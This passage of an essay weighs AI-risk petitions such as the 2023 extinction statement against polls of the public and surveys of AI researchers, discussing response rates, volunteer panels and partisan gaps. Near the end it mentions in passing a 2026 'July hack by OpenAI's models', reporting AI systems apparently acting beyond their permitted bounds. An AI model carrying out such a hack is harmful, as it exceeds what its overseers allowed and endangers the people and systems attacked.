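Roser would have left this poll out because YouGov recruits its panel from volunteers, but the AP-NORC poll has nearly as wide a gap. More than half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, so Bannon is not unusual among them. But Democrats were considerably more likely to think so, a difference that a list with one famous name from each side cannot show.

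Almost all of this evidence is American, while people anywhere can sign the superintelligence statement and Team Human's form. Greg Colbourn, the forum user who imagined that opinion elsewhere was similar, was probably wrong about attitudes to AI in general. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that more adults felt positive about AI than negative in 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup asked. He may still be right about the statement, because people can like the AI they use and oppose building a superintelligence.

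### The extinction sentence as a poll question

Pollsters can also show a statement's exact words to people who never volunteered to sign it. In June 2023, days after the Center for AI Safety published its sentence on extinction risk, Jamie Elsey and David Moss of the research organisation Rethink Priorities showed it to 2,407 American adults. *US Public Perception of CAIS Statement and the Risk of Extinction* (2023) reports that 59 percent of those asked whether they agreed with the statement did, while 26 percent disagreed. Of those asked whether they supported it, 58 percent did and 22 percent opposed it.

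The following month, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for stricter regulation, commissioned a YouGov poll of about 1,000 voters, in which 70 percent agreed that the risk should be a global priority. The 11-point difference could come from the answer options, from asking voters instead of all adults, or from how each pollster found its respondents. Both polls used online volunteers, so neither would have met Roser's standard.

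These polls probably overstate considered support. People tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding sentence when nobody offers the opposite view, and it feels strange to deny that preventing extinction should be a priority. Elsey and Moss also asked which of several dangers was most likely to cause human extinction. Fewer than one in ten people chose AI, and far more chose nuclear war. Many members of the public may therefore have read the sentence as Bruce Schneier did, agreeing that the risk should be a priority without expecting AI to cause extinction.

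Even so, the polls recorded that roughly a quarter of Americans disagreed with the sentence, which the signatory list could not.

### What AI researchers say when asked

Surveys can also test the conflicting claims of Dan Hendrycks, who thought many researchers were privately worried, and Chris Manning, who believed a large, quiet majority were not.

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. The survey ran in autumn 2023, and 2,778 people responded, about 15 percent of those contacted. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or leave humanity permanently and severely disempowered, at 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an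 outcome that bad.

Hendrycks and Manning could both find support in these results. Far more than a handful of researchers are worried, but on most wordings of the question a majority put the danger below 10 percent. About 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Someone with those views could honestly either sign the extinction sentence or decline. The respondents agreed most on what to do, with 70 percent wanting society to prioritize AI safety research more than it did.

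The calculation used for petitions shows how much the low response rate matters. If 38 percent of the 15 percent who answered saw at least a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, then at least about 6 percent of everyone contacted did. If everyone who ignored the email also saw that much risk, the figure would be 91 percent. Any estimate between those extremes depends on assuming that people who answered were like those who didn't. That assumption is more reasonable here than for a petition, because little in the invitation suggested that the survey would cover extinction, and optimists and pessimists could both answer it. But researchers who enjoy thinking about the future of AI were probably more likely to reply.

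Even the worst case is more informative than the curated list. If about half of the extinction sentence's signatories, say 350, were AI scientists, and Grace's team had contacted all of them, they would have made up about 2 percent of the roughly 18,500 researchers contacted.

Other surveys found more disagreement than a reader of the list would expect. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael et al., 2022) asked specialists in language technology whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only 36 percent agreed. The survey reached about 5 percent of its target population and predates ChatGPT's release.

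The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers 1,013 US-based experts identified from AI conference programmes. In the second half of 2024, 47 percent of them were more excited than concerned about AI and 15 percent were more concerned than excited. Among the public, 11 percent were more excited and 51 percent more concerned. Pew warned that its results represent only the experts who answered. The question was about AI in daily life, so an expert could choose "excited" and still worry about extinction. Even so, the experts were much more positive than the public, which is probably the opposite of what a reader would expect after taking the signatories of the 2023 sentence as typical of experts.

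All three surveys of researchers predate the events of 2026, including the July hack by OpenAI's models and the company heads' call for a slowdown, so they may be a poor guide to what researchers think now. Repeating a survey with the same questions can show whether views have changed. When Grace's team asked in 2022, the typical researcher expected an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2060. A year later, that date had moved up to 2047, but the median estimate on the main extinction question was still 5 percent.
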